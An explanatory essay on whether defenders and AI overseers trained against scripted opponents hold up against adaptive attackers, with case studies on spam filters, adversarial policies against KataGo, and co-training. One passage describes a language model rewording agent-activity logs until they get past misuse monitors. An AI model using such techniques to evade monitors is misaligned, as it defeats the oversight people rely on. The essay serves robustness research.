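# Do oversight skills learned against scripted adversaries transfer to adaptive ones?

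## Scripted opponents, adaptive opponents and how transfer is measured

An automated defender is a computer system that has to detect, check, filter or block what another party tries to get past it. Spam filters and malware scanners are familiar examples. Newer ones include programs that guard a network against intruders and language models that check the answers of other language models. A defender whose task is to watch or check another agent is called an *overseer*.

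Developers usually train defenders against opponents whose behaviour they fixed in advance. After deployment, the defenders face people and programs that study them and look for ways to evade them. Only some of the trained skill transfers, and measuring how much requires care because a defender can perform worse for two reasons. The new opponent may simply be unfamiliar, or it may have adapted to this defender's weaknesses.

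A scripted opponent follows fixed rules that do not depend on how the defender learned. The rules can include randomness and reactions to the defender's moves, as long as the same rules would apply against any other defender. A file of recorded attacks also counts as a script. An adaptive opponent changes its behaviour in response to the particular defender it faces, and may be a learning program, a language model or a person.

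Scripts are popular because they take few resources to run, and two teams can put their defenders through exactly the same attacks and compare results. The developers also know which items are attacks, so a program can grade every response. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say that language-model defences are tested on fixed attack sets partly because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, and argue that the results are misleading.

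Scripts also suit the way many defenders learn. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and sees the next state. Over many repetitions, often millions, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase its expected total reward. The standard mathematics assumes that the link between an action and what follows it stays the same throughout. This holds for a scripted opponent, which to the learner is just part of the surroundings, but not for an opponent that learns. Even so, a fixed attacker remains a common assumption in the 66 security papers that *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed.

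### Two doors and one inspector

Suppose a smuggler comes through a border post once a day by door A or door B, and an inspector can check only one door each day. Developers train the inspector against a scripted smuggler who uses door A on 80% of days. Write $V(d,a)$ for the expected score of defender $d$ against attacker $a$, which here is the share of days on which the inspector catches the smuggler. If the inspector checks A with probability $p$ and the smuggler uses A with probability $q$, the two meet when they pick the same door:

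$$V = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The training script has $q = 0.8$, so $V = 0.2 + 0.6p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Training therefore produces an inspector who always checks A and catches 80%. An inspector who copied the smuggler's proportions, checking A on 80% of days, would catch only 68%. Always checking A is completely predictable, but nothing in the training penalises that.

The same inspector then faces an unseen script, meaning a scripted opponent that played no part in training. This opponent uses A on 30% of days, and the inspector catches it 30% of the time. A smuggler who has watched the inspector for a week uses B every day, and the inspector never catches them.

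That last smuggler plays the best response, the attacker strategy that does most damage to one given defender:

$$b(d) = \arg\min_a V(d,a).$$

With $s$ for the training script and $u$ for the unseen script, the two losses are

$$\text{novelty loss} = V(d,s) - V(d,u) = 80 - 30 = 50 \text{ points},$$

$$\text{adaptation loss} = V(d,u) - V(d,b(d)) = 30 - 0 = 30 \text{ points}.$$

The novelty loss and the adaptation loss add up to 80 points whichever unseen script the tester picks, but the split depends on the script, because a novelty loss is always measured against a particular one. Had the unseen smuggler used A on 10% of days, the novelty loss would have been 70 points and the adaptation loss 10. Had he used A on 95% of days, the inspector's score would have risen by 15 points, and a careless tester would have reported excellent transfer despite an adaptation loss of 95 points.

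Exploitability uses a different baseline. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definitions for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game is the score that optimal play guarantees,

$$v^* = \max_d \min_a V(d,a),$$

and the shortfall of a defender is $v^* - V(d,b(d))$. (Their exploitability averages this shortfall over both players; with only the defender under test, one term is enough.) For the inspector, the worst case is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. That is largest at $p = 0.5$, so $v^*$ is 50%. The inspector who always checks A has a worst case of 0% and an exploitability of 50 points. One who tosses a coin each morning catches 50% of every smuggler and has an exploitability of zero.

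| | Always checks A | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Training script (A on 80% of days) | 80% | 50% |
| Unseen script (A on 30% of days) | 30% | 50% |
| Smuggler who has watched the inspector | 0% | 50% |
| Novelty loss | 50 points | 0 |
| Adaptation loss | 30 points | 0 |
| Exploitability | 50 points | 0 |

Tossing a coin loses the inspector 30 points against the training script, but it makes watching the inspector useless to the smuggler, who can know the odds exactly and still not know tomorrow's toss. The inspector can therefore publish a strategy in advance and commit to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the mathematics of inspection, covers this arrangement. Los Angeles International Airport has used the idea since August 2007, and *ARMOR Security for Los Angeles International Airport* describes the software that randomises its road checkpoints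 and dog patrols.

Losses mean little without the scores. An inspector who never checks anything catches 0% of every type of opponent, so he has no novelty loss and no adaptation loss. His exploitability of 50 points is the only one of the three measures that shows he is failing. Many security papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In this example, it is 100% minus the inspector's score.

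### A spam filter in 2004

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave an early formal statement of the problem. They observed that nearly all data-mining methods assume the data miner's actions don't affect the process that generates the data. Some methods allowed for drift, meaning data that change over time, but none allowed the change to depend on the classifier itself, as it does when a spammer rewrites his emails because the last batch was blocked.

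They modelled spam filtering as a game. The filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. It scored each word by how much more common the word was in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocked a message if the total score passed a threshold. The simulated spammer had full access to the filter and computed which changes would bring each message under the threshold with the least effort. In the simplest version, it could add up to 20 words to an email but not remove any.

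The filter was tested on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams, with blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing a spam. It missed 94 spams before the spammer adapted. When the spammer adapted by adding words, the filter missed all 481, so its catch rate fell from 80% to zero. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter still missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues also tested a change that was not made in response to the filter. They ran filters trained on this collection, which came from a linguistics mailing list, on a different set of emails. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained directly on the second set, whereas mail fitted to the filter had defeated it completely. The marginal difference is not quite a novelty loss as defined above, because it compares one filter with another rather than with its own earlier score, and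 the paper gives no figure for it.

Their remedy was a filter designed to account for tampering. For each incoming message, it estimates which original spams the spammer could have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities towards blocking it. Against the added words it missed 93 spams instead of 481, and against the synonyms 164 instead of 408. Those gains are large, but they came against a spammer who was still optimising against plain naive Bayes, as the filter's design assumed. In a longer contest the spammer updated his model of the filter every round, and the new filter did better than plain naive Bayes throughout. But the spammer's model was always a naive Bayes model, and the filter always had access to it. Dalvi and colleagues left the case of a spammer who knows about the improved filter to future work.

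Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it, and gave efficient methods for doing so against a simple class of filters. A determined attacker may therefore start without the knowledge and still acquire it. Security researchers mostly assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend the same assumption for machine learning, except for small secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract. Fresh randomness qualifies, so the inspector can keep the result of a coin toss secret.

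### Three tests of rising severity

The easiest test measures the defender against the opponents it trained on, which shows little more than whether it learned anything. Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack for training and testing tends to overstate robustness, even if it is the strongest attack known, because training has tuned the defence to that attack.

A harder test uses unseen scripts to measure the novelty loss. It detects whether a defender has memorised its opponents' habits, but it can miss a very large weakness if none of the scripts probes it.

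The most severe test is the fresh-attacker test. The testers freeze the defender so that it stops learning, then train a new attacker against it from scratch. Freezing gives the attacker an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, just as a script does for the defender, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed. The order also matters, because *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the developers then patch the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and a new one is needed.

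*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the procedure to Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. The researchers saved copies of Solly at several stages of training and trained new attackers against these frozen copies, with a separate attacker for each seat at the table. The attackers won about 1.0 unit per round against a copy with only 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against later copies. More self-play made Solly much harder to exploit, but the later copies still lost to attackers trained against them.

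A defender can hold its own against a very strong opponent and still be very vulnerable to a weaker one that has studied it. Testing against a skilled opponent is therefore no substitute for testing against one adapted to the defender. If an optimal smuggler tosses a coin, an inspector who always checks A catches him half the time, just as a coin-tossing inspector would, so the results don't show that the first inspector is predictable. Timbers and colleagues measured the effect in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. A near-optimal program playing a badly flawed one won only 30% of what a best response could have won. In Liar's Dice, it won 87%.

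Some experiments fall between the unseen script and the fresh attacker. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors that read records of an AI agent's activity and look for misuse. A language model got five attempts to reword each record that a monitor had flagged, and after each failure it was told where and why it had failed. It got 5 of 40 records past one monitor in one category of misuse and 2 of 40 in another. This attacker can adapt only its wording, because the agent's actions are already recorded. The researchers therefore decline to treat the figures as an estimate of how often a live adversary would escape detection.

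### What a failed attack leaves open

Whatever attacker $\hat{a}$ the testers manage to train, the best response does at least as much damage:

$$V(d,b(d)) \le V(d,\hat{a}).$$

One successful attack therefore sets an upper bound on the defender's worst-case performance that no later result can raise, but a failed attack sets no lower bound. Similarly, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a computer system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. He mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even another such year would not settle whether the password is safe.

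An attack can fail because the defence is good, but also because the attacker ran out of budget, used the wrong method or had a bug in its code. Carlini and colleagues report that such correctable bugs are very common. A smuggler who gets only one try and happens to choose door A leaves even the worst possible inspector with a perfect record.

The experiments of Timbers and colleagues include several misses of this kind, in cases where the right answer was known or easy to guess. One target was a poker player that always calls, meaning it matches every bet and never raises or folds. The learned attacker found 69% of the available exploit, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attacker did better, finding 99% to the older method's 65%. In chess, the attacker learned to beat a program saved after 50,000 rounds of training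 but failed against versions with 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues attribute this failure to the attacker never winning a game and so never receiving a reward to learn from. The chess program was far from unbeatable, since even with its full search it could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level five.

Computing budgets limit these experiments. The large-game experiments used 68 specialised chips for a day, and the researchers did not tune the attacks on the chess and Go programs because of the computation required. In Leduc poker, where direct computation gives the exact answer in 30 millionths of a second, the learned attack took 150 seconds to approximate it.

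There are partial remedies. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of systems with thousands of interacting agents, uses three attackers, each built by a different method, and counts only the strongest. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by modifying the defence so that it certainly has a hole, then running the same attack again. If the attack misses that hole, its failure against the original defence is very weak evidence that the defence works. Neither remedy turns a failed attack into proof, but a failure that survives both is stronger evidence.

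Successful attacks also need careful interpretation. The attacker has to stay within the limits that the defence claims to handle, or the result shows only that the claim was narrow. The attack also has to have happened. Herley points out that people keep adding countermeasures against attacks they have only imagined, and that no observation can show that such a countermeasure is unnecessary. Finally, a success doesn't show how hard it was to achieve. By the definition above, a chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns on move one. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training the attacker needed, which distinguishes the two programs.

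### Overseers and game players

Only some of the evidence on transfer comes from systems that oversee anything. These systems include detectors of malware and influence operations (covert propaganda campaigns), and verifiers that judge whether another model's answer is correct. When one of them scores 30 points lower against an adaptive attacker, that drop is a loss of oversight. Defences against jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads) are closely related to oversight. Programs that guard simulated networks are a mixed case, because they have to repair and isolate machines as well as detect the intruder, and a single score covers all of these tasks. Language models trained against an opponent model resemble overseers only when one of the two has the job of checking the other.

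Results from programs that play Go, StarCraft or poker bear on oversight by analogy, since these programs don't oversee anyone. Games are useful because they allow measurements that are rarely possible elsewhere. Their rules are complete, the winner is undisputed, and in the smallest games researchers can compute the exact best response and measure how far a trained attacker falls short of it. The analogy is weakest on false alarms, because a Go program has one opponent and can treat every move as hostile. The 2004 spam filter could have caught all the spam by blocking everything, but it would also have blocked the 2,412 honest emails it had to let through.

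## A superhuman Go program and three attempts to defend it

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran an early fresh-attacker test on simulated robots that play simple sports. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the players by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze a runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

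The runner's usual opponent stopped it in 47% of games, while the new blocker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The blocker lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

Perhaps the runner had simply never met an opponent on the floor. To check, Gleave and colleagues tried two unseen scripts, a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Each stopped the runner in less than 1% of games. The runner's score therefore rose from 53% against its usual opponent to over 99% against the scripts, and fell to 14% against the trained attacker. That is a novelty loss of about minus 46 points and an adaptation loss of about 85. (The scripts did better in a penalty shoot-out, where they won 30% to 50% of games.)

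The attack depended on what the runner saw of the blocker. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position, the blinded runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse against the usual blocker.

To repair the runner, they then fine-tuned it (continued its training) against a mixture of the new blocker and the usual one. The new blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they froze the repaired runner and trained another attacker against it, that attacker won at least as often as the first had. It won by tripping the runner up, and Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging because the repaired runner no longer seemed to fall over from confusion alone.

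These robots played worse than humans would, so their weakness might have come from poor play. Researchers could test this in Go, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human.

### How KataGo plays and how the attacker learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

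KataGo's neural network takes in a position and outputs promising moves and an estimated chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations, adding one position to the tree at each visit. More visits mean a more thorough search and stronger play. In self-play, the network learns to predict the move the search chooses and the eventual winner. As its predictions improve, so does the search, which then provides better moves to learn from.

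There were two reasons to expect this training to produce a robust player. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Also, if an exploit is easy to find, one copy of the program should find it during training and the other should learn to stop it.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in much the same way as KataGo, but it started from a small network with random settings and played against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When the attacker's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it queried KataGo's network for the likely reply, which required no access to the network's internal settings. Because a random player would lose every game to a superhuman one, training began against an early, weak version of KataGo with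 no search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with more visits.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. After only 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

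Repeating the attack against the patched program exposed a far more serious weakness. The second attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

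This cyclic attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, well beyond what KataGo needs to beat the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its strategy from its game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

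Two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those win rates are low, but a player of the attacker's general strength should have lost every game.

### Training on known attack positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players reported other versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

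Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, first attacked the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had received a year of this training and never lost to the original attacker. They fine-tuned the May attacker against it for 1,098 GPU-days. The fine-tuned attacker still won by capturing a ring, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536.

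Tseng and colleagues looked for a different weakness by training another attacker from an early copy of the original, saved before it had discovered the cyclic trick. The new attacker learned to set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently playing as if it could take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that was as good as dead survives. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

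After Tseng and colleagues disclosed both attacks, KataGo's developers added examples of them to its training. This worked well against the attackers it was meant to stop. Against the network of May 2024, the fine-tuned cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic attacker for only 293 GPU-days. It made bigger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine copied this attack by hand too. FAR AI, the research institute behind the study, describes in *Positional adversarial training* how he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

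An attacker from a separate experiment helps show how much of the December network's failure came from novelty and how much from adaptation. It had trained only against other defenders, so to this network it was an unseen script, and at 4,096 visits it won 36% of games. The attacker adapted to the network won 65%. Measured from the original attacker's 0%, novelty accounts for a loss of 36 percentage points and adaptation for at least 29 more.

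The figure is a lower bound because the attacker trained against the December network was not a best response to it. At 65,536 visits, that attacker won 27% of games against the December network, while the big-ring attacker, which was fitted to the May 2024 network, won 35%.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand works only after someone has noticed the attack, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process as a form of co-training. They started with the undefended 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained the defender until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

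After nine rounds, they played every attacker against every defender and set out the win rates in a grid. When the defenders had at least 16 visits per move, a clear pattern appeared. Each defender usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all earlier ones. Each attacker could typically beat the defender it had trained against and all earlier defenders. (Attackers five, six and eight were weak at this level of search, because their training had slowed down.)

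The defenders kept what they learned in earlier rounds, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to training data that still included games from every previous round. But their skill did not extend to the next variant of the attack. The other half of the grid, where new attackers play older defenders, suggests why the rounds kept going. If a new attacker also beats all the older defenders, the weakness it exploits was probably there from the start, and the repairs since then had missed it.

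The variants are nearly the same to a human. The rings differ in size and location, and the groups inside them differ in size, but anyone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the others. An amateur could almost always defend against the attacks by capturing the inner group.

The ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker, which had never played any of the intermediate defenders, from the same early copy that had led to the gift attack. It found its own complicated cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. A second fresh attacker, fine-tuned from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91%.

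Here, almost all of the defender's drop in performance came from attackers adapting to it, rather than from their being new to it. At 300 visits, the final defender won about 97% of games against the last attacker it faced in training. The cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 network was new to the defender but won only 5% of games. The fresh attackers were also new, but they were trained against the final defender itself, and they won at least 81%. The search settings were not identical in all these matches, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of more than 75 points is large enough to allow for considerable error.

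### A different architecture

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go using only self-play games. With enough search, it played at the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals.

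The original cyclic attacker, with no extra training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White an 80% chance of winning. When Tseng and colleagues swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate for White dropped to about 2%.

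This is good evidence that convolution isn't the only cause of the vulnerability, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack. They also trained a small convolutional program the same way for comparison. More self-play made both programs stronger and also more vulnerable to the original attacker.

### What the defences achieved, and at what cost

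The table gives the attackers' win rates by the number of visits the defender used. The last column compares the total compute that went into an attacker, including the earlier attackers it was developed from, with the total that went into the defender.

| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's share of defender's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
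| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 91% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big-ring cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | First fresh attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second fresh attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

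The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker beat the undefended program almost every time, while the two fresh attackers won 4% and 5% of games against the nine-round defender, and their training had stalled. *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, a summary by the researchers, describes the new attacks as taking more compute to find than those on an undefended KataGo. But when the defender searched only 256 visits, the first fresh attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended program.

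However, I would not read much into the 4% and 5%, because the ninth attacker won 42% of its games at sixteen times as many visits. A strong attack existed, and the fresh attackers failed to find it. They might have found it with longer training, since the original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

Training on known positions may also have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The cyclic attacker fitted to the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect it had few other options. But the big-ring attacker used a different shape and beat the same network more often at high search, with about a quarter as much fine-tuning. The researchers guess that the earlier attacker happened to settle on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve.

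The attack's compute as a share of the defence's depends on what counts as the defence. The first fresh attacker took 1,401 GPU-days to train, just under 5% of the 28,296 behind the nine-round defender. But 21,681 of those had gone into ordinary KataGo before the defence began. The defence itself, including the attackers it trained against, took about 6,600 GPU-days, so the attack used about 21% as much compute.

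Fine-tuning the cyclic attacker against the December 2023 network took about 11% as much computing as KataGo had used since its developers began adding attack positions. (The first version of the study put the figure at 19%.) Nearly all of KataGo's computing went into ordinary self-play, so the defence itself used much less, and the attacker's computing was a correspondingly larger percentage of that. The ratio was most extreme for the transformer, whose attacker had used almost five times as much computing as the transformer itself. Most of the attacker's computing came from the attack on KataGo, but the fine-tuning alone was equal to 73% of the transformer's.

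Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In every round, the repair took less compute than the attack that followed. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* calls the ease of defending against any fixed attack the one positive signal in the results. A defender that could respond to each new attack as it appeared would have the advantage in compute. A frozen defender can't respond, so an attacker can always train a new attack against it.

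The defence also somewhat reduced the program's playing strength. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 program beat the nine-round defender in 66% of games, though both remained far above human level.

### Why the repairs did not generalise

Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer offered an explanation that fits most of these results. Fights involving rings vary enormously. The ring may be large or small and may or may not have a safe space of its own, the group inside may be alive or dead, and each surrounding group may be a few moves or many moves from capture. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces them constantly, so the network learns to handle them. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to make up for that.

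An attacker needs only one of these situations. Once it has found a ring that works, it has little reason to look for others, so each round of co-training gave the defender many examples of nearly the same ring. The defender learned that variant, and the next attacker moved to another. Training on enough kinds of ring might make up for the network's weak generalisation, whereas a network that generalised as a human does would need only a few rings.

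The same explanation fits the gift attack, although it doesn't involve rings. The rule about repeated positions rarely matters, and the shape the attacker sets up is usually harmless. The developer found that the network's raw outputs didn't change when he changed the rule. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from the many positions where the rule makes no difference.

Further ordinary self-play seems unlikely to solve the problem, because both of the smaller programs became more vulnerable as they trained. The proposal to train on a much wider collection of attacks remains open, because nine attackers, all cyclic, are too few and too similar to test it. The obstacle is the amount of compute needed to find attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest attack methods that need less compute, training against populations of opponents (as in league training and double oracle), and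 defenders that keep learning while an attacker probes them.

Two later papers bear on these proposals. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations a game-playing program handles badly, without training an attacker. That could make it much easier to assemble a varied collection of failures. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers against the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable on a set of cyclic positions. Those positions come from the attack on KataGo, so for the hybrid they are a scripted test. The transformer defense also looked fairly safe against the original attacker until someone fine-tuned that attacker.

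When Tseng and colleagues later published the study at the AAAI conference, they still concluded that none of the defences withstands adaptive attacks. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but attacking those would have meant reworking the attack software, and they did not test them.

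## Training against many opponents in StarCraft, poker and other games

After nine rounds of co-training, the Go defender usually beat the attackers it had already met and lost to the next one. It trained against only one attacker in each round. Game researchers have developed several ways to train against many opponents instead, partly because training against a single opponent teaches narrow skills.

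Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how narrow the learned skills were. Their main test was a game of laser tag in which two agents move around a small map and see only the area near them. An agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The researchers repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. Each run produced two agents that had learned together. They then paired the first agent from one run with the second agent from another.

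If $\bar D$ is the average score of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ the average score of the new pairs, the proportional loss is

$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

On the smallest map, the score fell 34%, from 30.44 to 20.03. On the largest map, where the agents saw a smaller part of their surroundings, it fell 72%, from 20.15 to 5.71. Lanctot and colleagues call this effect joint-policy correlation.

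The new partners had learned the same game on the same map by the same method, and they had not adapted to anyone, so the loss comes entirely from their being unfamiliar. The score adds up both players' points, so it doesn't quite measure a defender's loss. Losses were 2% or less in two other games, where agents collected apples or walked to a destination and hardly needed to respond to each other.

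### Keeping old opponents

One remedy that takes little extra computation is to save copies of the opponent during training and keep playing against them. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested this on simulated robots. When each robot trained only against the latest version of its opponent, one side often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

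They then trained sumo wrestlers with four rules for choosing the opponent and had the trained wrestlers fight each other. Some wrestlers had a humanoid body and others had a four-legged "ant" body.

| Training opponents drawn from | Humanoid's win rate | Ant's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Last fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Last half of training | 63% | 36% |
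| All of training | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the opponent's latest version worked worst for both the humanoid and the ant, but how far back it helped to draw earlier versions from differed between the two. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over, so its opponent learns nothing, while an untrained ant is still hard to push out of a small ring.

Robots that trained for very long became specialised against their particular opponent, even when they also faced older versions of it. When three humanoid robots trained in a shared pool, the best was clearly stronger than the best of three trained separately. Pooling made little difference for the ant-like robots, perhaps because they behave much alike even when trained separately, so the pool added little variety.

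This project produced the runner that Gleave and colleagues defeated with a blocker lying on the ground, so training against old opponents had not protected it.

### Double oracle, worked by hand

Old copies accumulate whether or not they are useful, but the double oracle algorithm is more selective about opponents. It keeps a short list of strategies for each side and finds a mix for each that neither side can improve on using its own list. It then searches the full game for each side's best response to the other's mix, adds any response that does better to that side's list, and repeats the process.

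Suppose the smuggler at the border post can also wade across a ford, where a separate patrol catches 60% of people whatever the inspector does. The chances of being caught are:

| | Door A | Door B | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Inspector checks B | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Both lists begin with door A alone, so the small game has one entry and the inspector catches everyone.

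In the first round, the inspector cannot improve on 100%. The smuggler's best response to an inspector who always checks door A is to use door B, so he adds it to his list.

In the second round, the smuggler has two options and the inspector has one, so the solution of the small game is for the smuggler always to use B. The inspector's best response is to check B, so she adds that to her list. Each side now has two strategies, and the solution is for both to choose by coin toss, which gives a 50% chance of capture.

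The algorithm searches once more and finds no better strategy for either player. Using the ford would raise the smuggler's risk to 60%, and the inspector catches half of the smugglers who toss a coin, whichever door she checks. The algorithm then stops, having found the equilibrium of the full game without adding the ford.

This always works in a two-player game with finitely many strategies where one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as the best responses are exact. Each unfinished round adds at least one new strategy, so the lists must eventually stop growing, and when they do, neither side has a better response anywhere in the full game. However, the lists may have to grow very long. The simplest bad case is rock-paper-scissors, where the algorithm has to add all three moves because the only equilibrium uses them all.

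### Learned best responses

In most interesting games nobody can list the strategies, because each is a complete plan for every situation that might arise. Lanctot and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to find the responses. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), has four steps:

1. Give each side one policy that moves at random.
2. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average scores in a payoff table.
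3. Use the table to choose a mix of policies for each side.
4. Freeze each side's mix and train a new policy against it, drawing one opponent from the mix for each game. Add the new policies and return to step 2.

In effect, step 4 tests each side against a fresh attacker in every round, then keeps that attacker as a training opponent. The rule in step 3 determines the kind of training. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives alternating training, much like the nine rounds in Go. Weighting all previous policies equally gives an older method called fictitious play, and using the equilibrium mix gives double oracle. The equilibrium mix may give some stored policies no weight, so the new policy gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues prevented this by guaranteeing every policy a minimum weight.

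A faster version trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. With ten levels, the loss from re-pairing laser-tag agents fell from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. Five levels did almost as well as ten on the largest map, with a loss of 15.6%. But the agents scored about 7% less with their own training partners than agents trained the ordinary way did.

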